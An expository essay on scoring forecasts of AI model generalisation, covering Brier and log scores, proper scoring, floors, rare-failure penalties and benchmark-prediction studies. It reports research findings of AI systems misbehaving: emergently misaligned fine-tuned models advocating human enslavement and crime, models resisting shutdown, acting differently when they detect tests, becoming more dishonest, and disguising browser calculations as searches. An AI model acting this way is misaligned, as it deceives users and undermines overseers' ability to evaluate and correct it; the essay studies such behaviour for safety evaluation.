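# Scoring forecasts of how AI models generalise, and crediting the surprising ones

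## What is forecast, and why the forecast is graded

Forecasting how an AI model generalises means predicting, before anyone runs the relevant test, how the model will behave on inputs or tasks unlike those its developer trained or tested it on. The forecaster may be the developer, an outside expert or another AI model. After the experiment, a judge scores the forecast by comparing it with the result. The score matters mainly as evidence about the forecaster. Someone who repeatedly predicts unseen results correctly probably understands something about how the model generalises, so their predictions deserve more trust in situations that nobody will ever test.

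Many of the hardest cases come from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A developer who fine-tunes a model on coding examples expects it to write code differently and otherwise stay the same. A change in behaviour outside the domain of the data that caused it is a side effect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code that did not warn the user it was unsafe. On prompts unrelated to programming, the model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. This effect, which they named emergent misalignment, vanished when they gave the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as a class on computer security, so bad code alone does not explain it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang,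 Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and also produced it with wrong advice on health, law and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Betley and colleagues found this by accident during other work, and they list how to predict it as an open question.

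### Why predict what nobody has tested

A developer tests a model on a finite set of prompts, and users then put it in situations the set did not contain. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives several other reasons why test results can mislead. Testers tend to choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so the failure rate on those prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Models can also often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently during a test. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of the material from conventional evaluations as tests.

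More testing helps, but it can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a trial of a million, yet a popular model will produce it soon after release. Side effects are even harder to catch, because a tester who does not suspect a behaviour has no reason to look for it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 as an example. A dataset meant to teach it business skills made it more dishonest, and this was discovered only after deployment.

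Developers also have a practical reason to predict a model's behaviour before training it. They now mostly train a model, audit it and then repair the problems they find. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Forecasting* that this is slow and expensive, and that repeated repairs can fit the model to the tests that exposed the failure, or even teach it to hide the failure. A good enough forecast would let developers change the data before training.

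### Chan's prediction evaluation

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), a post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposed testing whether a developer can make such forecasts, in addition to testing the model itself. He called this test a prediction evaluation. In his worked example, a regulator must approve certain high-risk models before release.

1. The developer runs an initial set of evaluations on its model and submits the results.
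2. The regulator builds a second set, the test evaluations, with the same category of task but a wider variety of inputs. It puts the developer in a controlled, monitored environment where the developer cannot run them.
3. The regulator describes the test evaluations in detail. For each one the developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed.
4. The regulator or the developer runs the test evaluations. If the developer does it, someone has to make sure that it does not adjust the results to fit its predictions.
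5. The regulator compares the predictions with the results.

The second step matters most, because a developer that could run the withheld tests would just report the answers, and its accuracy wouldn't show whether it understood the model. Chan also suggests limiting the developer to a vaguer description of the tests, fewer initial results, less time or less computing power. Each limit makes a correct prediction more impressive, but if the limits are too tight, even a well-understood model would be unpredictable and every developer would fail the evaluation.

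A developer that scores close to 50% on the yes/no questions has done no better than chance, which Chan takes as a sign that it understands its model poorly. The regulator could then ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring, or block release until the predictions improve.

A coin flip would score about 50%, but that is too low a baseline for developers who have seen a model's initial results. Suppose the model succeeded at nine in ten of the initial tasks. If the new tasks are about as hard, a developer could score around 90% by answering "yes" to every question, using only those results. Chan leaves open what would count as good performance. One possible standard he raises is a comparison with a control group whose members know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. This is a much better baseline than a coin flip, since the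 group would notice the 90% success rate if allowed to see the initial results.

Chan is not sure that forecasting test results is worth the trouble. A developer in doubt about its model could skip the predictions and just run the wider set of tests, and if the model behaves safely on all of them, it may not matter that some results were surprising. The surprises do matter to the extent that deployment will go beyond those tests too, because a developer surprised by the wider tests should expect more surprises once people use the model. Chan's other doubt is harder to answer in advance. Perhaps nobody predicts these results well, or everyone predicts them about equally well, in which case the scores would not help a regulator tell developers apart.

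### An accuracy, a behaviour or a whole distribution

Chan's developer answers yes or no to the question "will the model succeed at this task?" Other forecasts can be less or more detailed, and which formula can grade a forecast depends on its form.

A forecast can be a number, such as the share of problems a model will solve or the rate at which it will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper behind OpenAI's post, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. They used the rate of each misbehaviour in the new answers as the forecast of its rate after release. They froze the forecasts before looking at the release data set aside for grading, although the method included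 a change made after the release. One of the 20 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2.

A forecaster can also predict whether a behaviour will appear at all, usually by giving a probability. Chen and colleagues built a set of more than 5,000 such questions. Each question specifies a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the forecaster estimates the probability that training on the dataset will make the failure more common.

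The most demanding form of forecast covers the whole distribution of a model's outputs. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The clearest example of this form is in Turner (2023), *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, which proposed that developers should have to predict those probabilities. A government would supply prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developer would state how likely the model was to continue with each of its leading candidates. The developer could not run the model, and could use a helper AI only if it could predict that AI to the same standard. It would pass if its average error stayed under a fixed tolerance. In June 2023 Turner stopped treating the test as a sufficient condition for releasing a model. Turner gave up the proposal altogether in March 2024, having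 stopped believing in deceptive alignment, the scenario in which a model behaves well in training while it privately pursues other goals.

The less detailed forms of forecast can be derived from the more detailed ones. Someone who knew the probability of every full answer a model might give could add up the probabilities of the deceptive ones to get a rate of deception, then compare that rate with a threshold to answer the yes/no question. But the rate can't be recovered from the yes/no answer, because "yes, deception will appear" is compatible with a rate of 3% or of 60%. A yes/no forecast therefore requires the least knowledge and is the easiest to get right by luck.

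### The running example

Suppose a developer is about to fine-tune a model on a thousand answers about car maintenance, many of them subtly wrong. Several forecasters read the data, and each states the probability that the trained model will deceive users more often on subjects unrelated to cars. The developer then trains and tests the model, and a judge decides which outcome occurred.

"More often" must be defined before training starts, so that forecasters don't argue about its meaning afterwards. Chen and colleagues give each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, each with exactly one misaligned answer, and sample the model's choice 20 times per question before and after fine-tuning. They count the failure as having appeared if the misaligned answer becomes more frequent by a statistically significant margin and the rise exceeds the drift they see when they fine-tune the same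 model on harmless data. They require the second condition because, with 200 paired questions, a rise of about half a percentage point can already be statistically significant. The rule is clear, but it measures how a model answers multiple-choice questions, which may differ from how it behaves in open conversation.

Forecasters also need to see the actual data, not just a one-line description. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content the same, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the training answers. A forecaster told only that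 "the data contain bad advice" would have had no way to foresee either result.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether the question can be answered at all. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how close each test prompt lay to the centre of the training data in the model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 pairings of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they averaged the prompts in groups and reported the layer of the model where the correlation was strongest. It also concerns only where misalignment will show up in a model that becomes misaligned, not whether the model will become misaligned.

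*From Data to Behavior* (2026) found that neither human annotators nor leading language models could effectively predict a model's behaviour by reading its training data when the cause was a hidden statistical signal in the text. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read ordinary-looking datasets and pick, from a list of eight behaviours, one that each dataset would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from random picking, which was that high because most of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours.

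### What the score has to do

A scheme for grading these forecasts should give forecasters their best average score when they report exactly what they believe. Grading yes/no answers for accuracy falls short, because a forecaster who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure both answer "yes" and receive the same mark. Penalising some errors more than others can make things worse. Chan observes that underestimating what a model can do is more dangerous than overestimating it, and that a regulator might therefore punish underestimates more heavily. Suppose the regulator deducts five points for a wrong "no" and one point for a wrong "yes". A developer who thinks the model has a 20% chance of success expects to lose 0.2 × 5 = 1 point by answering "no" and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points by answering "yes". The developer will therefore tell the regulator that the model can probably do the task, while believing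 that it probably cannot. Chan saw this problem and suggested also grading the developer's reasoning, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate. The usual remedy in forecasting is to ask for a probability and grade it with a formula such as the Brier score or the log score, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score.

The score should also separate insight from common knowledge, and honest forecasting does not ensure that it will. In Chen and colleagues' test questions the failure appears only about 22% of the time, so a forecaster who always answers "no" is right in about 78% of cases without looking at any dataset. The study by Ye and colleagues has a similar problem. About 67% of its datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, and a participant who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers did. GPT-5.6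 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 86% on the same datasets. It showed real skill by naming the behaviour the dataset was built for in 57% of trials, compared with 12.5% for a random pick, but most of its remaining credit came from answering "resists shutdown". To separate insight from common knowledge, a judge needs to work out how someone without special insight would answer each question, and write that down before the results come in.

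## Scoring the probability that a behaviour appears: the Brier score and the log score

Suppose a forecaster reads the thousand car-maintenance answers and concludes that there is a 70% chance that the trained model will deceive users more often. Write p for the probability the forecaster states and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the deception appears and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference:

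Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the deception appears and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = log₂ p if the deception appears, log₂(1 − p) if it does not

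With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits. The 70% forecast scores −0.51 bits if the deception appears and −1.74 bits if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores −1 bit. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. Dropping the minus sign gives the log loss, which is easier to compare with the Brier score because lower is better for both.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Under the scoring systems of the time, forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to state anything except what they thought.

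### More than two outcomes

A judge might ask instead whether deception will become more common, stay about the same or become less common. For questions like this, Brier's original formula adds up the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and its result, which is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. If a forecaster gives the three outcomes 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first one happens, the score is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This version runs from 0 to 2, and on a yes/no question its score is twice the simpler formula's. The log score works unchanged, because it uses only the probability of the outcome that happened.

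The two scores can then disagree about who did better. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives an example from a football prediction contest that also applies here. A 55/45/0 forecast gives the actual outcome a higher probability than the 50/30/20 forecast does, so it has the better log score, but its Brier score is 0.405, which is worse than the other forecast's 0.38. This happens because the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen, which MacKay finds rather unfair. With three or more outcomes, the log score and rescaled versions of it are the only proper scores that avoid this. On a yes/no question the problem can't arise, since p also fixes the probability of the other outcome.

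### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who reports their true belief can expect a score at least as good as any other report would bring. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory, but for the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let q be the probability the forecaster believes and p the one they report. The expected loss is

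q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= q − 2qp + p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) depends only on the forecaster's belief q, so the report p does not affect it. The other term, (p − q)², is zero if the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% therefore expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if they report 70%. Reporting 100% adds 0.3² = 0.09, for an expected loss of 0.30.

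The log score is strictly proper too. As p rises, the expected score changes at a rate proportional to q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is positive while p is below q and negative once p is above it, so the expected score peaks at p = q. The forecaster who believes 70% expects to lose 0.88 bits by reporting 70% and 1.10 bits by reporting 90%.

Absolute error, the distance between p and y, rewards exaggeration, unlike squared error. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + (1 − 2q)p, which is a straight line in p and so is lowest at one end. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) show in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the best report is therefore always 0% or 100%, unless the forecaster believes exactly 50%. For a forecaster who believes 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected absolute error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 100% gives only 0.30.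 A developer graded this way would round every forecast to 0% or 100%, and a regulator could not tell how unsure the developer was.

Yes/no accuracy loses the same information, because it gives every forecast above 50% the same score. It is proper, since reporting your true probability never lowers your expected score, but it isn't strictly proper, because rounding a forecast above 50% up to 100% doesn't lower the score either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes/no questions.

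Some schemes reward both a right answer and an honest probability. A judge might ask a forecaster to name the behaviour a dataset will cause and state how likely that answer is to be right, then give one point for a right answer and subtract the loss on the stated probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) examines this combination as a way to train language models. It works well with the Brier score, because an honest forecaster whose answer has probability q of being right expects q − q(1 − q) = q² points, so a likelier answer always has a higher expected score.

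Adding the log score to a point for being right can reward deliberate nonsense. With the log score in bits, an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected total of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 points. A forecaster who names a behaviour that is certain not to appear, and gives it a probability of 0%, scores exactly 0. That is better than the expected total for any answer with less than about a 77% chance of being right, so a judge who wants to combine the two should use the Brier score.

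### Rare failures

Many safety questions concern very rare behaviours. Suppose a model deceives the user in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and a judge treats each conversation as a separate yes/no question. One forecaster gives the correct probability of 0.1%, and another says 1%, which is ten times too high.

| Expected loss per conversation | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
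| Brier | 0.000999 | 0.001080 | 8% |
| Log (bits) | 0.0114 | 0.0211 | 85% |

The Brier score barely penalises the tenfold error, because the penalty for a wrong report is (p − q)² and 0.1% and 1% are only 0.9 percentage points apart. Saying 60% about a fair coin incurs a Brier penalty of 0.01, over 120 times the penalty for saying 1% instead of 0.1%. Under the log score, the coin error's penalty is only about three times as large. MacKay gives the general rule that, for small errors, the Brier penalty for a given distance from the truth does not depend on q, while the log score's penalty is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which makes it about 250 times as large at 0.1% as at 50%.

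Williams and colleagues' forecast of calculator hacking, which was too low by a factor of about 20, shows how much the choice of score can matter. If a judge scored it conversation by conversation, the error would raise the expected Brier loss by about 0.03% and the expected log loss by about 23%, compared with a perfect forecast.

The log score also treats the two directions of error differently. The penalty for forecasting 1% when the true rate is 0.1% is 0.0097 bits per conversation, while the penalty for forecasting 0.1% when the true rate is 1% is 0.0203 bits. Under the Brier score, the penalty is 0.000081 for both errors. For rare failures, the log score gives a regulator the heavier penalty on underestimates that Chan considered, and forecasters still do best by reporting the probability they believe.

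MacKay describes a way to pay an earthquake forecaster that is closely related to the log score. A forecaster who gives an earthquake probability p earns 1 − p whatever happens, and loses ln(1/p) if an earthquake occurs. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and says so, gives up almost nothing in a normal period. Raising the forecast to 10% would reduce the loss in an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3, but would give up nearly a tenth of the pay every period. A 10% forecast maximises expected pay only for a forecaster who believes the risk is 10%.

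### Forecasts of zero, and what a floor does

A forecaster who gives a behaviour a 0% probability gets a Brier loss of 1 and an infinite log loss if the behaviour appears. That one forecast makes their average log loss infinite, however good their other forecasts were. MacKay compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can't keep playing. But people and language models do give 0% when they mean "very unlikely", and a judge who has to rank them needs finite scores.

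The usual solution is a floor, a lowest probability that the judge will use in the calculation. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) sets it at one in a million, with a matching ceiling just below 100%. The judge's choice of floor determines the penalty for false certainty. The penalty for a wrong forecast of 0% is about 20 bits with this floor, but would be about 10 bits with a floor of one in a thousand.

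A floor can also make the score improper, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet*, a method for training language models to forecast news events. Suppose the judge looks up the probability of the outcome that happened and raises it to 1% if it is lower. A forecaster who believes the behaviour has a 2% chance of appearing, which is above the floor, expects to lose 0.141 bits by reporting 2%. If the forecaster reports 0% instead, it loses nothing if the behaviour doesn't appear and 6.64 bits if it does. The expected loss is then 0.02 × 6.64 = 0.133 bits, which is less than for the honest report.

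For yes/no questions, the judge can fix this by adjusting both probabilities, so that a report of 0% counts as 1% for "yes" and 99% for "no". A forecaster who believes 2% then expects to lose 0.147 bits by reporting 0%, which is more than they expect to lose by reporting 2%. Forecasters whose beliefs are below the floor still gain nothing by reporting them honestly, because 0%, 0.1% and 1% all receive the same score. A judge who cares about the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 therefore needs a floor well below 1 in 1,000, or can use the Brier score, which needs no floor.

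Mistakes by the judge also affect low forecasts. If a behaviour has a 0.1% chance of appearing and the judge records the wrong outcome in 1% of cases, the judge will record "yes" about 1.1% of the time. A forecaster who knows this does best under either score by reporting 1.1%. Paleka and colleagues calculate the effect of such errors under the log score when the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the judge is wrong 5% of the time, a forecaster who never goes below 9% or above 91% gets a better expected score than one who always reports the true probability. The worry is realistic, since they cite an error rate of 1–5% for one set of questions settled by automated search. A judge's error rate should be much lower than the failure rates under test, or the scores will mostly reflect how well forecasters predict the judge's errors.

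### What an average Brier score hides

A Brier score means little unless you know how common the behaviour is. A forecaster who gives the behaviour's overall frequency b for every case has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears half the time and 0.0475 for one that appears 5% of the time. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns that the score can be low simply because an event is very rare or very common. On Chen and colleagues' questions, a forecaster who gave the overall failure rate of 22% every time would score about 0.17, which would be a respectable result on questions where failure and success were equally common.

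Averaging over questions with different frequencies makes this worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% frequency and 50 with a 5% frequency. A rare-event expert predicts the rare events perfectly but has no special knowledge of the even-chance questions. A generalist has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves the score on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

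| Average over all 100 questions | Brier loss | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No special insight | 0.149 | 0.643 |
| Rare-event expert | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Generalist | 0.099 | 0.487 |

The generalist clearly wins on the Brier score, although the rare-event expert has achieved something far more remarkable and, if the rare events are dangerous failures, far more useful. On the log score, the generalist wins only narrowly. The Brier figures come from Paleka and colleagues' example, and the log figures follow from it if the generalist reaches 0.15 with well-founded forecasts of about 82% and 18%. Changing the score doesn't solve the problem, because even-chance questions have more uncertainty to remove under either score. The judge should report rare and common behaviours separately, or decide in advance how much each group counts.

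### Training a forecaster on each score

Language models increasingly make these forecasts, and their developers can use a scoring rule as the reward in training. Rewarding only correct answers does not discourage overconfidence, so a proper score is the natural choice. The same forecast is ideal under every strictly proper score, but a model in training never reaches that ideal, and the choice of score affects what it learns.

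Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five strictly proper scores. They trained several versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, changing only the score used as the reward. They then tested each version on 965 held-out questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". The five scores were the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two members of the beta family, whose settings determine where on the probability scale errors count most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) those near 50%.

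| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score, natural logarithm (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Ranking (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
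| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Ranking is the chance that a question that came out "yes" received a higher forecast than one that came out "no". The log reward produced the best log score and the lowest calibration error, while the Brier reward produced the best Brier score and the best ranking.

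Most of these gaps are too small to base a choice on. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the log-trained models had an average Brier score of 0.1651, against 0.1662 for the Brier-trained models, and the two groups tied on ranking. The log-trained models were still better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066.

A statistical breakdown of the errors showed a clearer difference, which also held in the repeated runs. The Brier-trained models drew more relevant information from the evidence, while the log-trained models had less systematic bias and less random scatter. Scatter matters less to someone who can combine several forecasts from the same model. In the original comparison, the Brier-trained model led on both the Brier and the log score when Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts per question.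 They limited every probability to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the experiment can't show which reward is better for very rare failures.

A training method can also distort a proper score after calculating it. GRPO, a common method, samples several forecasts for the same question, compares their rewards and, in its standard form, divides the differences by the spread of rewards within the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues prove that this division can shift the forecast the model learns to give, because the spread depends on which outcome happened. In their experiments, it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer checking only accuracy would have missed the problem. Turtel and colleagues left the division out to avoid this distortion.

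### Which score for which question

The choice of score can change which forecaster ranks first. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared a wide range of proper scores on forecasts of world events and found that the conclusions varied greatly from one score to another. A judge should therefore choose the score before seeing any forecasts, based on the decision that the forecasts will inform.

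The Brier score suits the car-maintenance question and others where the behaviour has a fair chance of appearing. Its penalties are never infinite, so one careless 0% can't outweigh a hundred good answers, and an occasional mistake by the judge does limited harm. The score can also be split easily into parts that show where a forecaster went wrong.

The log score is better for rare failures if the judge announces a low floor, applies it to both probabilities and settles outcomes very reliably. A regulator who would release a model that fails once in 1,000 conversations but block one that fails once in 100 needs a score that clearly separates forecasts of those two rates.

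The log score is also preferable for questions that build on one another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that deception appears and, if it does, a 20% chance that it extends to medical advice. If both happen, the log losses are 1 and 2.32 bits. The total, 3.32 bits, equals the loss on a single question about both events, to which the forecaster would give 10%. The Brier losses are 0.25 and 0.64, which total 0.89, but the loss on the single question is 0.81, so the Brier result depends on how the judge divided up the questions. *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification* (Benedetti, 2010) shows that the log score is the only strictly proper score that adds up in this way and ignores the probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen.

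Calculating both scores takes almost no effort, and Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both, along with calibration. If the two scores rank forecasters differently, the judge should look first at the forecasts close to 0% and 100%, where the scores differ most.

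## Scoring a predicted accuracy or rate

A judge often wants to know how much a model's behaviour will change, as well as whether it will. For the model trained on faulty car-maintenance answers, the judge might ask what share of its answers will be deceptive, or what percentage of 200 questions about motorcycle repair it will get right. A forecaster can answer with a single number, and the judge can grade it by its distance from the result. Forecasters are usually unsure, so the best number to report depends on how the judge measures that distance.

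### What a single number means

If the forecast is x and the result is y, both in percentage points, the two common measures are the squared error, (x − y)², and the absolute error, |x − y|. A forecaster minimises the expected squared error by reporting the mean of their probability distribution for y, because that error is the squared distance between x and the mean, plus the variance of the distribution, which doesn't depend on x. The expected absolute error is lowest at the median, the value that the result is equally likely to land above or below. Raising x by one point adds a point of error if the result lies below x and removes a point if it lies above, so raising x reduces the expected error until half of the probability lies below it.

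The mean and the median can be far apart when a forecaster suspects a side effect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the training does little harm and 1% of answers are deceptive, and a 30% chance that it does broad harm and 41% are deceptive. The median is 1% and the mean is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 41% = 13%.

| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.0 | 480 |
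| 13% | 16.8 | 336 |

If scored by absolute error, the forecaster should report 1%, which omits a 30% chance of disaster. Squared error would instead lead them to report 13%, a rate they are sure will not occur.

A judge who asks for "a prediction" and chooses the error measure afterwards can end up giving a less informed forecaster the better score. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. A "statistician" who knew the process behind the values reported the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the values were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean. When a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge reported the median instead, the error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that a judge must either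 announce the measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a measure that matches it.

Percentage error, the absolute error divided by the result, is a particularly bad way to score predicted misbehaviour rates. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its model will misbehave 10 times in 1,000 conversations and a 20% chance that it will do so once. Reporting 10 gives an expected percentage error of 0.2 × 900% = 180%, while reporting 1 gives 0.8 × 90% = 72%. The developer therefore scores best by reporting the rate it considers unlikely, which also makes the model look safer.

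For rates that might differ by a factor of ten or more, a judge can use the absolute difference between logarithms. This still rewards forecasting the median, since taking logarithms doesn't change which value is in the middle. Williams and colleagues' forecast of calculator hacking was only about 0.03 percentage points too low, but on a logarithmic scale it was too low by 4.4 doublings. The judge also needs a rule for observed rates of zero, which have no logarithm. A misbehaviour with a true rate of 1% will be absent from about 13% of tests with 200 answers.

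### Predicting benchmark scores from a description

The largest test of such forecasts uses absolute error. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVALCAST, a set of 2,290 benchmark results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o taken from published papers. Each result comes with a description of the task and test procedure, from which a language model removed the benchmark's name and all scores. The forecaster reads the description and predicts the score from 0 to 100. As in Chan's prediction evaluation, the forecaster can't run the test, but here it also sees no initial results.

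The baseline forecast for every question is the average score of the whole test set. Skill is the share of the baseline's error that a forecaster removes, or 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error). For GPT-5 on results from 2025 papers, skill is 1 − 14.8/23.0 = 36%.

| Forecaster | Questions | Mean absolute error | Baseline's error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,523 results from 2025 papers | 14.8 | 23.0 | 36% |
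| Qwen3-32B | the same | 19.6 | 23.0 | 15% |
| Average of the most similar descriptions | the same | 21.2 | 23.0 | 8% |
| Seven PhD students | 140 predictions of accuracy | 19.6 | 21.7 | 10% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 79 newly released results | 14.1 | 25.5 | 45% |

The students specialised in language processing and machine learning. They each made 20 predictions, with two or three minutes per question and no outside sources. A lead of two points across 140 predictions is weak evidence that they had any skill. GPT-5 did better on the same questions.

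The baseline has two flaws, with opposite effects on how hard it is to beat. It uses the test set's own results, which no forecaster could have known, and this makes it harder to beat. But it is a mean, and the median minimises absolute error, so always predicting the test set's median score would have done at least as well and probably better. The students were also asked for a "predicted accuracy" without being told whether to give a mean or a median.

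Memory probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5's skill, though it might have memorised some of the results. Its error was almost the same on papers from 2023–2024 (14.7) as on papers published after its training data ended (14.8). For the 79 newest results, Park and colleagues collected the forecasts before outside search engines had indexed the papers, and discarded any forecast for which GPT-5 had found the paper.

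An error of 14.8 points is large, but forecasts this rough can still put tasks in the right order. GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would solve 68% of some word puzzles written for live radio and 14% of the same show's week-long challenges. The actual figures were 65% and 6%. When Park and colleagues compared pairs of subsets from the same benchmark, GPT-5 ordered them correctly nearly 20 percentage points more often than Qwen3-32B, although the two models' average errors differed by only four or five points. A developer choosing which of two tests to build first may care more about the order than the exact scores.

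None of these figures show how well GPT-5 could estimate its own error. A forecast of 60 could come from a forecaster who expects a result between 58 and 62 or from one who wouldn't be surprised by 30 or 90, and both would get the same absolute error. GPT-5's confidence ratings did give some indication of its accuracy. On the newest results, the 23 forecasts in which it reported more than 50% confidence had an average error of 9.3 points. But a confidence rating doesn't give a range of expected results, so a judge can't check it against the outcome.

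Forecasts of future models have the same problem. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering. If the result had been 77%, a reader could not have told from the 87% alone whether to distrust the method. When the researchers tried the method on past results from other benchmarks, its typical error (root mean squared error) was 9.5 percentage points, which suggests that a ten-point miss would not have been unusual.

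### When underestimates cost more

The heavier penalty on underestimates that Chan considered would encourage exaggeration, and for a numerical forecast the amount is easy to calculate. Suppose the regulator deducts four points for every percentage point by which a developer underestimates the model's accuracy, and one point for every percentage point of overestimate. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the deduction if the result is above it, and increases the deduction by a quarter as much if the result is below. The developer therefore minimises its expected deduction by raising the forecast until it believes the result is four times as likely to fall below as above, which is the 80th percentile of its belief.

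If that belief is a bell curve centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 80th percentile is 68.4%. Reporting 68.4% gives an expected penalty of 14.0, compared with 19.9 for reporting 60%. Under the regulator's own formula, 68.4% has the lowest expected penalty, so the developer isn't misbehaving by reporting it. It does harm when the regulator reads it as the developer's best guess.

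One remedy is to ask for the 80th percentile openly and keep the same penalties. Statisticians call this penalty the quantile loss or pinball loss. For the percentile τ, written as a fraction, it is

τ × (y − x) if the result is above the forecast, (1 − τ) × (x − y) if it is below

With τ = 0.8, the two weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the same 4-to-1 ratio. With τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best report is the median.

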